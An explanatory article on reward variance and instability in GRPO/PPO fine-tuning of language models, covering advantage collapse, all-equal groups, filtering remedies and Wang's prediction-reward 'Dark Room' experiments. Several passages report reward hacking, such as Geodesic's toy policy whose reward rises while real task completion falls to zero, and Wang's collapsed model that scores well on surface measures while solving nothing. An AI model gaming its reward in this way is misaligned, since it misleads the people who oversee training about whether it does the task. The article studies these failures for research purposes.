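# Reward variance and reward hackability as predictors of instability in policy-gradient fine-tuning

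## Policy-gradient fine-tuning in groups, and what counts as instability

Policy-gradient fine-tuning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task, after the model has learned to write by predicting text. A program or another model scores each attempt, for example on whether it correctly answers a mathematics problem or completes an errand in a simulated house. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, so training makes behaviour that scores well more likely. Researchers call the model a policy because it assigns a probability to everything it might write or do next.

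Training repeats a loop, often a few hundred times. The trainer (the software that manages the process) gives the model a prompt, samples several complete answers and scores each one. Each complete answer is a rollout; where the model acts over many turns, as in a game, the rollout is the whole episode. All the rollouts for one prompt or starting state form a group. The trainer converts each score into an advantage, which is positive if the rollout beat some reference score and negative if it fell short. It then updates the model's parameters to make rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Each repetition samples new rollouts from the updated model. Because the model generates its own training data, a bad update also degrades the next batch of rollouts, and some runs never recover.

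One possible early warning that such a run will fail is the spread of scores within a group. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) proposes adding a second factor, hackability, which is roughly how far the policy can raise its reward without getting better at the task. This two-factor proposal comes from a single preprint by one independent researcher and is best treated as a hypothesis.

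### From scores to updates

For a prompt q and a group of G rollouts y₁ … y_G, the basic update follows this estimate of the gradient:

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ | q)

Here θ is the model's parameters, J is its expected reward, and π_θ(yᵢ | q) is the probability it gives to rollout yᵢ. The gradient ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ | q) is the direction to move the parameters to make that rollout more likely. The reward enters the formula only through the advantage Aᵢ, which multiplies this gradient and so determines whether the update moves the parameters in that direction or the opposite one, and how far.

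Methods differ mainly in how they compute Aᵢ. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, compares each reward rᵢ with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The small constant ε (10⁻⁶ in Wang's experiments) keeps the division defined when all rewards are equal. Every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so a muddled step in a successful answer becomes more likely along with the good ones. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation is called std normalization. Some trainers can skip the division, which gives mean-only normalization. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for an open-source training library, describes a setting for this and warns that the division may bias training according to question difficulty.

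Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is older than GRPO and doesn't need groups. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the remaining reward from each point in a rollout. The advantage measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. In verl, another open-source trainer, PPO then rescales these advantages over the whole batch. GRPO is attractive in large part because it doesn't need memory for a critic. A third method, RLOO (LOO stands for leave-one-out), compares each rollout with the mean of the other rollouts in its group, without dividing the result. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, points out that RLOO is equivalent to GRPO without the division if the trainer makes only one update per batch.

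A group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 has a mean reward of 0.25, so the success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation has two common formulas. One divides the sum of squared deviations by four before taking the square root, which gives 0.433, and the other divides by three, which gives 0.5.

| Method | Advantage of the success | Advantage of each failure |
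|---|---|---|
| Mean-only normalization | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Std normalization, dividing by 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Std normalization, dividing by 0.5 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| RLOO | 1.00 | −0.33 |

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the first formula for the standard deviation. Wang gives a maximum of 1.5 for four values, which fits the second formula, so the advantage sizes in the two papers are not directly comparable for small groups.

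Every row of the table has the same signs and the same three-to-one ratio, so for this group alone, dividing by the standard deviation only lengthens the step. When groups share a batch, the division also changes their relative weight. If the group above shares a batch with one whose rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the squared advantages under mean-only normalization add up to 0.75 in the first group and 1 in the second. After division by the standard deviation (first formula), they add up to 4 in both, so a group with little spread gets the same total weight as a group with a lot.

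PPO and GRPO both compute the ratio of a token's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated it, and both stop crediting further change once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. This clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, but it cannot keep training stable over many batches. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models with both methods on several simple tasks. On two of them, a slot-machine choice task called Bandit and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the runs improved early and then collapsed, though later with PPO than with GRPO.

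### Four quantities that go by the name of reward variance

Papers and dashboards use "reward variance" or "reward standard deviation" for at least four different things.

| Quantity | What it measures | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group spread | Differences among rewards for the same prompt, usually averaged over groups | Repeated attempts at a prompt turn out differently |
| Between-group spread | Differences among the groups' mean rewards | Some prompts are much easier than others |
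| Pooled spread | Differences among all rewards in the batch, ignoring the prompt | Either of the above |
| Component spread | Differences in one term of the reward, such as a format bonus | Rollouts differ on that term |

Only the within-group variance enters the GRPO formula. Suppose a batch holds two groups of four rollouts, each with a reward of 0 or 1. If one group always succeeds and the other always fails, every advantage is zero and the batch produces no update. If each group has two successes and two failures, every rollout has a nonzero advantage. The pooled variance is 0.25 in both cases because half of the rewards are 1, but it lies entirely between the groups in the first case and entirely within them in the second. With groups of equal size, the pooled variance is the average within-group variance plus the variance of the group means, so it can look healthy even when there is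 no training signal.

Component spread matters because many reward functions add several terms. Wang's main experiments use ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that the model does through text. Success adds 10 points, each invalid action subtracts 0.1, and some runs add a small reward for correctly predicting the next observation. In a group where every rollout fails, the success term has no spread, but the total reward still varies because of the smaller terms. The spreads of the terms may not add up to the spread of the total, since a rollout can score high on one term and low on another.

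Even the first quantity depends on what counts as one member of a group. In Wang's GRPO runs, each step of an episode is a separate sample, so the trainer computes the mean and standard deviation over all the steps of four rollouts, up to 200 values, rather than over the four rollout totals.

Trainers commonly log the mean reward but differ in whether they log its spread within groups. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the average within-group standard deviation. Hugging Face also describes a standard deviation for each reward function, without specifying whether it covers a group or the batch. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, for a trainer of image-generating models, lists the average within-group spread and the share of groups with zero spread. By contrast, AgentScope's *trinity.trainer.verl.utils module* provides the mean, maximum and minimum of scores, rewards and advantages, and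 RLinf's *Training Metrics* lists the same three figures for advantages, along with the rollout reward. Someone with only those logs cannot recover the within-group spread. Similarly, Wang's runs stored only batch averages of the separate reward terms, so the share of the spread that came from the prediction reward is unknown.

### Stall, drag, collapse and reward hacking

A run stalls when it stops improving because its updates carry little or no signal. The signs are flat task performance together with either a near-zero gradient or identical rewards in most groups. In one of Wang's runs, a 1.7-billion-parameter model training on puzzles with hidden rules finished at 10.7% success, when random valid actions would have achieved 7.7%. Its gradient was about a twentieth the size of a larger model's on the same recipe. A model that has mastered its training tasks also has a flat curve and identical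 rewards, so diagnosing a stall requires checking the level at which performance flattened. He and colleagues call the loss of signal "advantage collapse", which counts as a stall here because zero advantages leave the model roughly where it was. They warn that loss and accuracy curves look stable while it happens.

Drag means that a run ends well below a matched baseline (a run with the same settings minus the suspected cause) without falling to zero. It is the hardest of the four to establish. When Wang rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for improving its predictions, it averaged 28.1% success on ALFWorld over its last six checks, against 49.5% for the baseline. Those checks covered only 32 episodes each, and on a larger test of 140 games the figures were 32.1% and 42.9%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Another run, which rewarded the model for reporting confidence, matched the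 baseline's 49.5% during training but scored 38.6% on the larger test. Whether a run counts as dragging can therefore depend on how many episodes the evaluation includes. The label also affects a predictor's score, because Wang counts dragging runs as healthy when grading a warning rule, so the rule is not penalized for missing them.

Collapse is a sharp fall in task performance from which the run does not recover. It is easy to recognise, but its date depends on the definition. With the prediction reward and std normalization, Wang's 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 34.4% success at step 25, began a steady decline around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. A warning at step 40 would have come about 5 steps before the decline and 45 steps before the zero. For scoring, Wang dates a collapse from the first check in a lasting stretch at or below 6.5% success. In one run this was step 130,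 five steps before the first exact zero. In the RAGEN experiments, Wang and colleagues use looser signs, including a plateau or drop in average reward and spikes in the size of the gradient. A plateau alone is equally consistent with a stall. They also read the transcripts and found that varied reasoning early in the Bandit task gave way to fixed, repetitive phrasing.

Detecting reward hacking requires both the proxy reward used in training and a separate measure of the intended task. In a hacked run, the proxy reward rises or stays high while the separate measure stays flat or falls. Geodesic gives a toy example in which an honest solution succeeds on 80% of tasks and a hack always earns the reward. If the hack starts out rare enough, the policy first learns the honest solution and its average reward approaches 0.8. With more training, the hack takes over and the reward climbs toward 1,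 while the share of tasks the policy actually completes falls toward zero. Someone watching only the reward would see steady improvement. If the scorer marks each attempt 0 or 1, the within-group spread in reward also vanishes at the end, as it would if the model had mastered every task. The policy in this example chooses among three actions, and Geodesic offers the example as an aid to intuition rather than proof that language models behave this way.

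Reward hacking and collapse can occur together. Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model beside a healthy one of the same size. The collapsed model solved no tasks, but it did better than the healthy one on every surface measure in the logs. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, against 17.3% for the healthy model, and its predictions were always in the required format.

But a run can also collapse without any apparent reward exploitation. In three of Wang's runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the prediction task was an extra supervised exercise that earned no reward. Two of the three still fell to zero success, one after reaching 71.9%. A measure of how easily the policy can exploit its reward gives little basis for predicting such a collapse.

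### What a forecast has to beat

Spread and hackability may accompany these failures without helping to predict them. A forecast can use only what is known when it is made, either before training or at some early step, and it must specify which failure is expected and by when. It must also be more accurate than simple forecasts, such as one based on the run's current success rate or one that assumes the run will end the way most runs with similar settings do.

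Across 245 setups, He et al. measured the share of groups with no reward spread over the first 100 of 500 training steps. A straight-line fit on that share accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. That is a strong relationship, and the measurement requires no extra computation. But the setups covered five model sizes, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes, all of which the operator knows before training starts. A large model working on suitable problems would probably finish ahead of a small one on unsuitable problems, whatever the early share was. A harder test is how much the early share improves a forecast that already includes model size, problem difficulty and group size.

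## When rewards within a group stop differing

GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward contributes nothing. If every reward equals c, the mean is also c, and each rollout's deviation from it is c − c = 0. The standard deviation is also zero, so std normalization gives an advantage of 0/(0 + ε) = 0. Mean-only normalization and RLOO also give zero. The zero advantage multiplies each rollout's gradient, whether c is the reward for success or for failure.

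The parameters may still change, because many trainers add terms to the objective that don't depend on the reward. A common one is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it was when reinforcement learning began. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) works through this case for agents that operate phone screens. When a group's rewards are all equal, only the KL penalty is left, and it pulls the policy back toward the reference model. Momentum from earlier batches and weight decay (a slight shrinking of the parameters at each step) can also change a policy that receives no signal.

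Groups with identical rewards also weaken the update from the rest of the batch. *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) points out that the trainer averages the loss over all rollouts, including those with zero advantage. If half of the rollouts have zero advantage, the gradient is half as large as it would be without them. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the batch gradient, which offsets some of this reduction.

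### How often pass/fail rewards agree

Suppose each rollout earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the policy succeeds on a given prompt with probability p. The trainer samples g independent rollouts, and a fraction m of them succeed. Because 0 and 1 are their own squares, the mean of the squared rewards is also m, so the variance within the group is m − m². Averaging over all the groups the trainer might sample gives:

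E[m] = p

E[m²] = p² + p(1 − p)/g

E[within-group variance] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/g = p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

A group is all-equal if every rollout succeeds, which has probability p^g, or if every rollout fails, which has probability (1 − p)^g. The chance of an all-equal group is therefore p^g + (1 − p)^g. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, derive both formulas. For groups of eight they give these values:

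| Success rate p | Expected within-group variance | Chance that all fail | Chance that all succeed | Chance of an all-equal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.017 | 85.1% | about 0% | 85.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.042 | 66.3% | about 0% | 66.3% |
| 0.083 | 0.067 | 50.0% | about 0% | 50.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.140 | 16.8% | about 0% | 16.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.219 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.140 | about 0% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
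| 0.90 | 0.079 | about 0% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.98 | 0.017 | about 0% | 85.1% | 85.1% |

When each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.083, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.917⁸, or 0.500, and the chance that all eight succeed is negligible. The rewards are therefore identical in about half of such groups. Aphale and Liu prove that for any group size of three or more, exactly one value of p below 0.5 makes the rewards identical half the time. This value is 0.159 for groups of four, 0.042 for sixteen and 0.021 for thirty-two, so doubling the group size roughly halves it.

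Larger groups are an inefficient way to get groups with mixed rewards. At a success rate of p = 0.02, moving from groups of eight to groups of thirty-two lowers the share of groups whose rewards are all equal from 85% to 52%. But one group of thirty-two uses as many rollouts as four groups of eight, which would yield 0.6 mixed groups on average, compared with 0.48 for the single large group.

Both formulas apply to one prompt at a time. If prompts differ in difficulty, using their average success rate in the formulas overstates the variance and understates the share of groups whose rewards are all equal.

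### Small spreads and slow learning

Many rewards are not pass/fail, so a group's rewards can be nearly equal without being identical. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound that covers this case:

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

V(x) is the expected reward for prompt x, L is the maximum output length, and γ measures how sensitive the model's token scores are to its parameters. The standard deviation is over everything the policy might write for x, not just one sampled group. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound on the gradient's size falls by a factor of 100. The bound does not depend on the average reward, so the gradient for a prompt can vanish while the policy is still doing badly on it. A similar bound holds for PPO.

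The bound is only an upper limit, so a large spread does not guarantee a large gradient. It also applies to the gradient of the raw expected reward, before normalization by the standard deviation. That normalization can turn a tiny but nonzero spread into a full-sized update.

Razin and colleagues tested this in practice by training two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low reward with almost no spread. On one of these, NarrativeQA, the initial spread of a prompt's rewards correlated at 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed its average reward. For supervised training, which imitates reference answers, the correlation was only 0.05. The low-spread prompts were therefore not just prompts that no method could improve.

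The policy's failure to sample good answers did not fully explain the problem. The researchers tested this on small classification tasks, where they could compute the exact gradient over every possible output. Reinforcement learning still made little progress on the low-spread examples, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly and rewarding varied output did not help on NarrativeQA. A supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised the training reward from 0.101 to 0.537, and one with 40% of the steps and 1% of the labelled examples achieved 96% of the full phase's result.

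*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same lead author, applies this reasoning to reward models, which are networks trained to score answers as people would. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. But a model can rank every pair correctly while giving all the likely answers almost the same score. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. It also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve true quality arbitrarily more slowly than training with a very inaccurate one that gives more variance.

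That second proof uses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible output, and both proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters broadly supported the theory. The most useful result for forecasting may be that the same reward model can produce high variance with one policy and low variance with another. The variance therefore can't be determined from the reward function alone, and it can change as the policy trains.

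### Too much supervised training

A long supervised phase may remove the useful spread that a short one can create. Aphale and Liu tested this by training Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 coding problems with worked solutions and saving five checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data (epochs). They then trained each checkpoint for 400 steps of GRPO, with groups of eight, a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Every 50 steps, they tested the model on 40 problems, measuring pass@1 (the chance that one sampled program passes all the tests) and pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten does).

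| Supervised epochs | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO, larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.553 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The checkpoint with the best pass@1 had the lowest entropy and the lowest peak after GRPO. Aphale and Liu explain this as a cycle in which low entropy makes the rollouts alike, their rewards stop differing, and the policy loses the signal it needs to recover. By step 200 of one run, the 5.8-epoch policy's pass@1 had fallen to 0.020, where the formula predicts that 85% of groups are all-equal. That percentage is calculated from the success rate on test problems,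 not counted from training groups.

The size of the damage depends on the evaluation. The peaks, measured with 20 samples per problem, differ by 0.325 between the shallowest and deepest checkpoints. With 128 samples per problem after training, the difference was 0.044. All five checkpoints, including the one with the most entropy, scored lower on that larger test than they had before GRPO.

The timing does not fully fit this explanation either. The deepest checkpoint started with a pass@1 of 0.187, where the formula gives only about 19% of groups with all-equal rewards. By step 50 its pass@1 had dropped to 0.085, just above the point where half of the groups lose their signal. Most groups were probably still producing updates during that first drop, so something else must have caused most of it. Vanishing variance could help explain why the policy then stayed weak, though its pass@10 recovered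 from 0.176 at step 200 to 0.331 at step 400.

For comparison, Aphale and Liu put four checkpoints of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B through the same procedure, and all four improved slightly. These checkpoints began with a pass@1 between 0.351 and 0.413, where at most 3.2% of groups should be all-equal. The 0.083 threshold alone would have classified all nine checkpoints as safe, because every Qwen checkpoint also started above it, by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. Yet Aphale and Liu claim in their conference abstract that the threshold correctly classified both models before any reinforcement learning.

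Entropy did better, with a rank correlation of +0.69 with peak pass@10 across 15 runs. Pass@1 had a slightly stronger correlation, at −0.75, although Aphale and Liu say in their slides that entropy is the better predictor. The number of supervised epochs, which the experimenter already knows, orders the five average peaks perfectly, while entropy misplaces the 3.8-epoch checkpoint. Their proposed cutoff of 0.18 missed the 3.8-epoch checkpoint in the run they used to set the cutoff, and it flagged the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which they recommend.

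The strongest evidence against forecasting from initial variance comes from an attempted repair. Aphale and Liu took the deepest checkpoint and applied label smoothing, which trains the model to leave some probability on every token. Its pass@1 rose to 0.600. At that value, the formula gives an expected variance of 0.21, close to the maximum, and fewer than 2% of groups with all rewards equal. Yet the model collapsed in a single GRPO run, where its pass@10 never exceeded 0.214, the worst result in the study.

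### Template collapse and the signal-to-noise argument

A model may also keep producing varied text that has little to do with the prompt. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) calls this template collapse. Entropy can't detect it, because a policy that picks at random from a stock of generic phrases has high entropy on every prompt. The paper instead estimates mutual information, which here means how much a piece of reasoning reveals about the prompt that produced it. The model computes the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. If the probability is usually highest under the true prompt, the reasoning depends on the prompt. With 64 prompts and complete template collapse, the true prompt would rank first about 1.6% of the time.

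Their explanation again starts from low reward variance. The researchers sorted prompts into six equal buckets by within-group variance and measured the gradients from the reward and from regularization (the KL penalty and an entropy bonus) in each. The reward gradient grew with the variance, while the regularization gradient stayed about the same size, so regularization makes up a larger share of the update on low-variance prompts. Regularization acts on the model in the same way whatever the prompt, and the researchers argue that over many updates this makes the model's responses to different prompts more alike.

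They describe this as a signal-to-noise problem. The signal is the part of the gradient that comes from meaningful differences between rollouts, and the noise comes from sampling luck and regularization. They can't observe the signal separately, so they use reward variance as a proxy for the signal-to-noise ratio.

To test the causal claim, the researchers divided prompts into quartiles by reward variance and trained a separate run on each. Task performance and mutual information both fell steadily from the highest-variance quartile to the lowest. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled which prompts each run trained on. The quartiles probably also differed in difficulty, since prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves tend to have low variance.

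In a separate test, the researchers compared diagnostics across runs with different regularization and filtering settings. The best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. Mutual information also declined before task success did. The 0.39 correlation is modest, and some of it may reflect the settings, since stronger filtering tended to raise both mutual information and success. The researchers did not test how well reward variance predicts task success, because they used it for filtering and did not include it among the diagnostics.

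High variance can also be misleading. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a slippery grid, the researchers varied how often the agent's moves had random results. Selecting high-variance prompts helped when up to 50% of moves had random results, but not at 80% or above, where differences in reward mostly reflected luck.

### Repairing or discarding all-equal groups

If lost signal causes poor training, restoring it should help. He and colleagues define the advantage-collapse rate as the share of groups in a batch whose reward standard deviation is below a tiny threshold, typically 10⁻⁶. In the 245-setup comparison, their fitted line was:

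final accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × early collapse rate

A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of groups with all-equal rewards was therefore associated with a final accuracy about three points lower. In the main experiments, six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters had average collapse rates between 28% and 45% under ordinary GRPO.

He et al. tried to restore the signal by adding virtual rewards to all-equal groups. These rewards change the mean and standard deviation but have no text attached, so the policy cannot learn to produce them. If eight failures each have a reward of 0, adding one virtual reward of 0.1 raises the mean to 0.011 and the standard deviation to 0.031, which gives each real failure an advantage of about −0.35. For eight successes, the method adds a virtual reward below 1, and each real success gets an advantage of about +0.35. The update therefore discourages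 all of the failures or reinforces all of the successes, but a near miss and a hopeless attempt still get the same advantage.

Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was roughly 4 to 6 points higher than with GRPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, five of the six models still scored lower than they had before any reinforcement learning, so restoring the signal didn't eliminate all the losses caused by training.

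The reported collapse rate also fell, to between 11% and 18%, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers may have included the virtual rewards when calculating it. If so, adding those rewards would lower the rate automatically. When they added virtual rewards only to all-correct groups, the share of such groups dropped from 15.2% to 4.2%, although reinforcing uniform success should make it more common.

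Filtering is the simpler remedy. The trainer can drop all-equal groups from the update, or it can replace them by sampling more prompts, as a GRPO variant called DAPO does. He and colleagues compared these options on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with three seeds:

| Method | Accuracy on MATH | Share of rollouts used | Relative rollout cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.0% | 100% | 1.0 |
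| Drop all-equal groups | 67.1% | 62.4% | 1.0 |
| DAPO | 68.3% | 54.4% | 1.8 |
| Virtual rewards | 74.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

Dropping the groups gained only about 2 points, not much more than the variation between seeds. A small gain makes sense because those groups contributed no reward signal.

Wang, Gui and colleagues filter more aggressively. They keep the prompts with the highest reward variance until these account for a set share of the batch's total variance, such as 90%, so they can also remove prompts whose rewards differ only slightly. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised peak success on the Sokoban puzzle from 12.9% to 28.9%, but left it unchanged at 97.9% on an arithmetic game. Across 40 combinations of task and training setup, they report that peak scores rose in 30, tied in 2 and fell in 8. Peak scores don't show whether a filtered run later collapsed.

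Another option is to stop a group before its rollouts finish. Zhai and Wang compare the first ten actions of eight household-task rollouts and end the group if the sequences are nearly identical. In a sample of 100 groups, the rule would have stopped 21, of which 17 ended with equal rewards. Over four training runs, it cut training time by 10.7% and raised success on 50 unseen tasks by 2.5 percentage points, or little more than one task.

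None of these filters creates a training signal on a prompt that the policy always fails. Updates from other prompts may still make that prompt solvable, because they change the same parameters. If they don't, filtering only saves the compute that further attempts would use.

### Failure and mastery look the same

In the table of pass/fail groups, success rates of 0.02 and 0.98 give the same variance and the same share of all-equal groups. Real batches contain both all-fail and all-succeed groups. Among the 100 household-task groups that Zhai and Wang sampled from a 7-billion-parameter model, 25 were all-fail, 61 were mixed and 14 were all-succeed, so more than a third of the all-equal groups were successes. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct. The resulting collapse rate of 40% would be the same if those two figures were swapped.

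The share of groups whose rewards are all equal also tends to rise during ordinary training. Hu and colleagues found that the proportion of advantages within 0.01 of zero grew from 14% early in training to 48% later. They attribute this to the policy becoming more consistent, which makes all-fail and all-succeed groups common. An alarm that fires whenever variance falls would therefore go off in many successful runs.

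Logging the all-fail and all-succeed shares separately resolves most of the ambiguity. The mean reward alone can't, because a mix of mastered and hopeless prompts can produce a middling value. A persistently high all-fail share is good evidence of a stall. A high all-succeed share means the policy has little left to learn from those prompts, at least as measured by the scorer.

Collapse is harder to predict from variance, because a zero advantage doesn't change the policy. For performance to fall, something else has to change the parameters, such as regularization, momentum or updates from groups whose rewards still differ. The quartile experiment in *RAGEN-2* suggests that low variance can leave a policy more vulnerable to these other influences. But a collapsed policy fails every rollout, so its rewards have no variance either. Collapse and low variance will therefore appear together in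 the logs even when the collapse came first.

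## When normalization magnifies small reward differences

Standard-deviation normalization brings a reward spread of 0.01 and a spread of 10 to the same scale, so almost identical rewards can produce a full-sized update, even though identical rewards produce none. This does little harm with a pure pass/fail reward, because a group in which every rollout fails has no spread to enlarge. It becomes a problem when a designer adds a small shaping reward that differs between failed rollouts. Wang studied this case using a reward for predicting what happens next.

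### The Dark Room experiments

The preprint's title refers to a puzzle about theories in which brains act to minimize surprise. An agent built that way should shut itself in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. Wang argues that GRPO can produce such an agent when it trains a model on a reward for accurate prediction.

The study lists 74 training runs, a few of them unfinished. Nearly all use Qwen3, a family of open models, with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Besides ALFWorld, the environments include WebShop, a simulated shop where the model must find and buy a product that fits a description. A standard run samples eight groups of four rollouts per step for 150 steps, about a quarter of the usual budget for ALFWorld. Wang wrote predictions for the main runs and published a cryptographic digest of each before its run finished. The digests show that nobody edited the predictions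 afterwards, but they don't show that Wang made them before training began.

At every step the model fills in a short form about the next observation, including where it will be and whether it will see any objects. A program checks the form against the real observation and gives it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The shaping reward is the change in this score since the previous step, multiplied by a coefficient λ, normally 0.1:

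prediction reward at step t = λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

Over an episode the intermediate scores cancel, leaving λ times the difference between the last score and the first. The total is therefore at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task. The reward resembles potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof doesn't cover it. The proof requires a score that doesn't depend on the policy, and here the policy makes the predictions that the program scores.

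Even so, a reward worth at most 1% of success looks harmless. On ALFWorld and WebShop, Wang completed eleven runs that kept the reward at a fixed coefficient with ordinary std normalization, and all eleven collapsed. The ALFWorld runs at the three model sizes went as follows:

| Model size | Best success rate in any check | Zero success from | Baseline without the prediction reward, 140 games |
|---|---|---|---|
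| 1.7 billion | 18.8% at step 15 | step 30 | 17.9% |
| 4 billion | 34.4% at step 25 | step 85 | 42.9% |
| 8 billion | 40.6% at step 20 | step 65 | 45.0% |

Wang predicted that the largest model would remain stable longest, but it didn't. Wang's revised explanation is that stability depends on how quickly a model learns the task relative to how quickly its outputs become predictable, and that the 8-billion-parameter model did both faster. Wang proposed this after seeing the results, and three runs are too few to test it.

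### Why a smaller coefficient doesn't help

In an all-fail group, every rollout has the same task reward C. Let s_i be rollout i's total change in prediction score, and suppose for now that no rollout contains an invalid action. Its reward is then C + λs_i. The group mean is C + λs̄, where s̄ is the average of the totals, and the standard deviation is λσ_s, where σ_s is the standard deviation of the totals. Std normalization gives:

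A_i = λ(s_i − s̄) / (λσ_s + ε) ≈ (s_i − s̄) / σ_s

The coefficient multiplies both the top and the bottom, so it cancels. This is Wang's Proposition 1. For example, suppose four failed rollouts have totals of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6:

| Total s_i | Reward above C, λ = 0.1 | Reward above C, λ = 0.01 | Advantage with std normalization, either λ | Mean-only advantage, λ = 0.1 | Mean-only advantage, λ = 0.01 |
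|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.16 | −0.03 | −0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | −0.39 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

(The standard deviation here is computed by dividing by three.) Cutting the coefficient tenfold shrinks the mean-only advantages tenfold but leaves the normalized ones unchanged. A single success would also remove the problem. If the rollout with a total of 0 had completed the task and earned 10, the standard deviation would be about 5, and the three failures would all have advantages of about −0.50, differing by less than 0.01.

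The cancellation holds only while the prediction reward supplies most of the spread. Each invalid action subtracts 0.1, which is the most the prediction reward can total. Suppose the rollout with the highest total contains one invalid action. At λ = 0.1 the four advantages become −0.15, 0.44, 1.02 and −1.32, so prediction still separates the other three rollouts. At λ = 0.01 they become 0.46, 0.50, 0.54 and −1.50, and the update does little except discourage the invalid action. Reducing λ therefore does help in a group like this one. The constant ε also ends the cancellation when λ is small enough, but in the table's example λ would have to fall to about four millionths before ε halved the advantages.

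Proposition 2 covers the case where every rollout predicts equally well. Then σ_s is close to zero and the prediction reward contributes nothing to the advantage, so normalization fully magnifies any remaining differences in invalid actions. If the rollouts don't differ in invalid actions either, the advantages are zero, as in any group with identical rewards.

### Pooling steps permits larger advantages

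The example treats each rollout as one value, but Wang's trainer pools up to 200 individual steps. Under std normalization, the largest possible advantage among n values is (n − 1)/√n, which occurs when all but one of the values are equal. This maximum is 1.5 for four values and about 14 for 200. Wang measured advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9 in all-fail groups, which would be impossible if the trainer compared four rollout totals.

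Pooling also makes the 0.1 limit on an episode's total ineffective. Suppose the prediction score alternates between 0.5 and 1. The step rewards then alternate between +0.05 and −0.05 and nearly cancel over the episode, but their standard deviation is about 0.05, so each step gets an advantage of about +1 or −1. Wang's setup updates each response on its own step's reward, so a good prediction is rewarded immediately and the matching subtraction falls on the next response. The two therefore don't cancel in the updates.

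### From failed groups to predictable behaviour

A policy can improve its predictions by learning how the simulated house works, or by choosing actions with predictable results, such as repeating an action that changes nothing. Wang proposes a feedback loop that begins with the all-fail groups common early in training. In those groups, the magnified prediction reward favours predictable steps. The policy then explores less and completes fewer tasks, so more groups fail entirely and the prediction reward has more influence on the next update.

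In the run with groups of eight, the share of all-fail groups rose from 0.5–0.6 early on to 1.00. It stayed there while measured success was zero, but that follows almost by definition, so only the earlier rise is informative. In the baseline and mean-only runs, the share fell to about 0.25.

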